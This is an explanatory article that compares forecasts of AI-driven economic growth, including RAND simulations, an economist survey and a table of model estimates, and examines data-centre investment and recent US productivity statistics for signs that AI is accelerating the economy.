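The RAND study *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them in production and research. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 under different assumptions. Growth averaged 2.0 percent a year in the Tool World and 5.8 percent in the Agent World, where the median was 4.6 percent. By 2045, the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy.

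Agents were bound to do better in most runs, because the model ties the number of workers and researchers in Tool World to the human population. The size of their advantage depends mainly on how many AI workers a given amount of computing hardware can run. Nobody knows this number, and the top of Sytsma's range for it is a thousand times the bottom.

The simulations also seem to show a threshold. When AI agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth is only slightly faster than in Tool World, but when they make up at least 90 percent, it is more than 25 points faster by 2045. This is partly because the model adds AI researchers to human ones. If both are equally productive, a 25 percent AI share increases research by a third, while a 90 percent share increases it tenfold. The 90 percent figure is therefore not comparable with the 13 percent of tasks in the explosion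 condition, and it doesn't mean that automating half of all research tasks would achieve little.

Sytsma assumes that AI is safe and that displaced workers move smoothly into other jobs. The model also has no explicit limit on electricity, even though some runs contain thousands of times as many AI agents as people.

### What economists expect

Surveys do not depend on a single model. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Chicago Fed working paper, reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding track records and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expects US growth of 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, slightly more than most official forecasts.

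In a scenario where AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. AI experts expect 5.3 percent. With similar technology, Binder's automated economy would double in size about every two years.

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it will arrive. This contradicts Cunningham, who attributes the disagreement mainly to differing views of AI capabilities. Economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow adoption, but also ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. These could plausibly slow growth for a decade, but it is harder to see why they would hold it to 3.5 percent twenty years after robots could do most work.

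The survey may not represent economists as a whole, since only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, but the results changed little. The answers also predate much of 2026's AI progress. Economists gave a 39 percent chance to a "slow" scenario in which AI can do half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day by 2030.

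### The forecasts side by side

The table adds three forecasts from Cunningham's list: one by Goldman Sachs, one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and one by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. It also includes Epoch AI's GATE model and the estimates by Jones and Tonetti and by Moll and Imas. Cunningham lists the figures for Korinek and Suh and for GATE as additional growth, but they are total growth rates.

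| Forecast | Horizon | Growth or gain | Work done by AI | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 10 years after wide adoption | 1.5 points a year more productivity growth | Up to a quarter | No |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 20 years | About 18 percent a year | All | Not needed for the result |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 10 years | Productivity up 0.66 percent in total | 4.6 percent | No |
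| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 10 years | Productivity up 6.8 percent in total | 30 percent | No |
| GATE, 2025 | To 2035 | World growth of 30 percent a year | Rising towards all | Only for software and chips |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | To 2035 | GDP up 1.5 percent in total | About 10 percent | No |
| Sytsma, 2025 | To 2045 | 5.8 percent a year with agents | Varies by simulation | Yes |
| Karger and colleagues, 2026 | Late 2040s | 3.5 percent a year if AI advances rapidly | AI able to do most tasks | Left to respondents |
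| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | To 2040 | Nearly 10 percent a year in the faster case | Rising each year | Yes |
| Moll and Imas, 2026 | 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5 percent a year | Not specified | Not assumed |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | To 2030 | GDP up 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent in total | 4, 12 or 30 percent | Weak effect |

Growth forecasts depend more on how much work AI takes over, and how quickly, than on whether they include automated research. Korinek and Suh get 18 percent growth from machines replacing workers, while Sytsma includes automated research and gets 5.8 percent. In forecasts where AI does less than a third of the work, growth does not exceed 3 or 4 percent a year, except in Anthropic's substantial and extreme scenarios, where the whole change happens within a few years.

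Moll has bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent a year through 2033. Moll would narrowly lose if growth matched Anthropic's extreme scenario. A win would still leave open whether AI had raised growth to 3 percent or to 10 percent.

### Growth from building data centres

AI already affects GDP, mostly because companies are building data centres. In *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that the US economy would hardly have grown in the first half of 2025 without this investment. The Richmond Fed attributes nearly 92 percent of growth in that period to investment in AI, and finds that this investment contributes more than the dot-com boom did.

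Such figures overstate what the boom adds. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces. If an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, $60 million of it on imported chips, US GDP rises by $40 million. Federal Reserve economists quoted by the Turkish news site Harici say that these imports, and the lack of a separate category for AI in the national accounts, make AI's contribution to GDP hard to measure. Without the boom, some of the builders, electricity and money would also have gone to other projects.

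Building data centres adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. In a $30 trillion economy, an extra $300 billion of investment in one year adds 1 percentage point to growth, or 0.4 points if 60 percent of it is spent on imports. If spending then stays at the higher level, it adds nothing to growth the following year. To have a lasting effect, the data centres have to make the rest of the economy more productive.

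### Productivity from using AI

Many US workers use AI, but few companies depend on it. The San Francisco Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* reports that 37 percent of US workers used generative AI in August 2025. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau figures showing that 18 percent of firms used AI late that year. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found in mid-2026 that most firms used it lightly or not at all. They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity is still small and that the recent improvement in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread.

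The newest Bureau of Labor Statistics *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, reports that output per hour in US business outside farming was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Within the third quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, as output rose and hours worked stayed the same. That is a rise of only 1.2 percent over the quarter, and the annual rate in the second quarter was 2.1 percent.

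Revisions make the quarterly figures even harder to interpret. In November, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6 percent, well below the present 4.9 percent. The first estimate of the annual increase was also lower, at 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*). Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, explains that government statisticians had raised their estimate of GDP growth in the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent.

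By the productivity formula, using AI raised productivity by about 0.3 percent between 2024 and mid-2026, or a little over 0.1 points a year. The revision alone changed annual productivity growth by 0.3 points. An effect that small would be undetectable in these statistics, so failing to see one is weak evidence against AI's usefulness.

Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the past year and has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019. The national figures show no sign that AI has begun to speed up factory production.

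### Signs that the loop has reached the wider economy

Korinek and colleagues expect nearly all the difference between their three scenarios to appear after 2027, so current data fit all of them. The table compares current values with the two faster scenarios.

| Indicator | Latest value | Substantial scenario, 2030 | Extreme scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 4.3 percent, annual rate, third quarter of 2026 | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
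| Growth of output per hour | 2.4 percent over the past year | Above 5 percent | Above 15 percent |
| Growth of total factor productivity | 1.0 percent a year, five-year average to 2025 | 2.3 percent | 7.3 percent |
| Share of all work done with AI | About 1.4 percent, mid-2026 | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Workers' share of income | 52.7 percent, lowest since 1947 | Down 4 points | Down 15 points |
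| Growth of manufacturing productivity | −0.1 percent over the past year | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Speed of AI research | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic (METR) | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Research output per dollar outside computing | No regular statistic | Not modelled | Not modelled |

Total factor productivity is a better test than output per hour, which can rise when companies buy a lot of servers, even if the servers are a poor investment. Workers' falling share of income fits the scenarios, but it has been falling for decades and could keep falling without AI.

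The measures in the last three rows relate most directly to the feedback loops. So far only AI research shows a clear acceleration, and METR measured it at one company. If the loop were spreading, manufacturing productivity would start to rise and other fields would get more results from the same research budget. Total factor productivity would also keep growing quickly after spending on data centres levelled off, which a construction boom alone could not cause.
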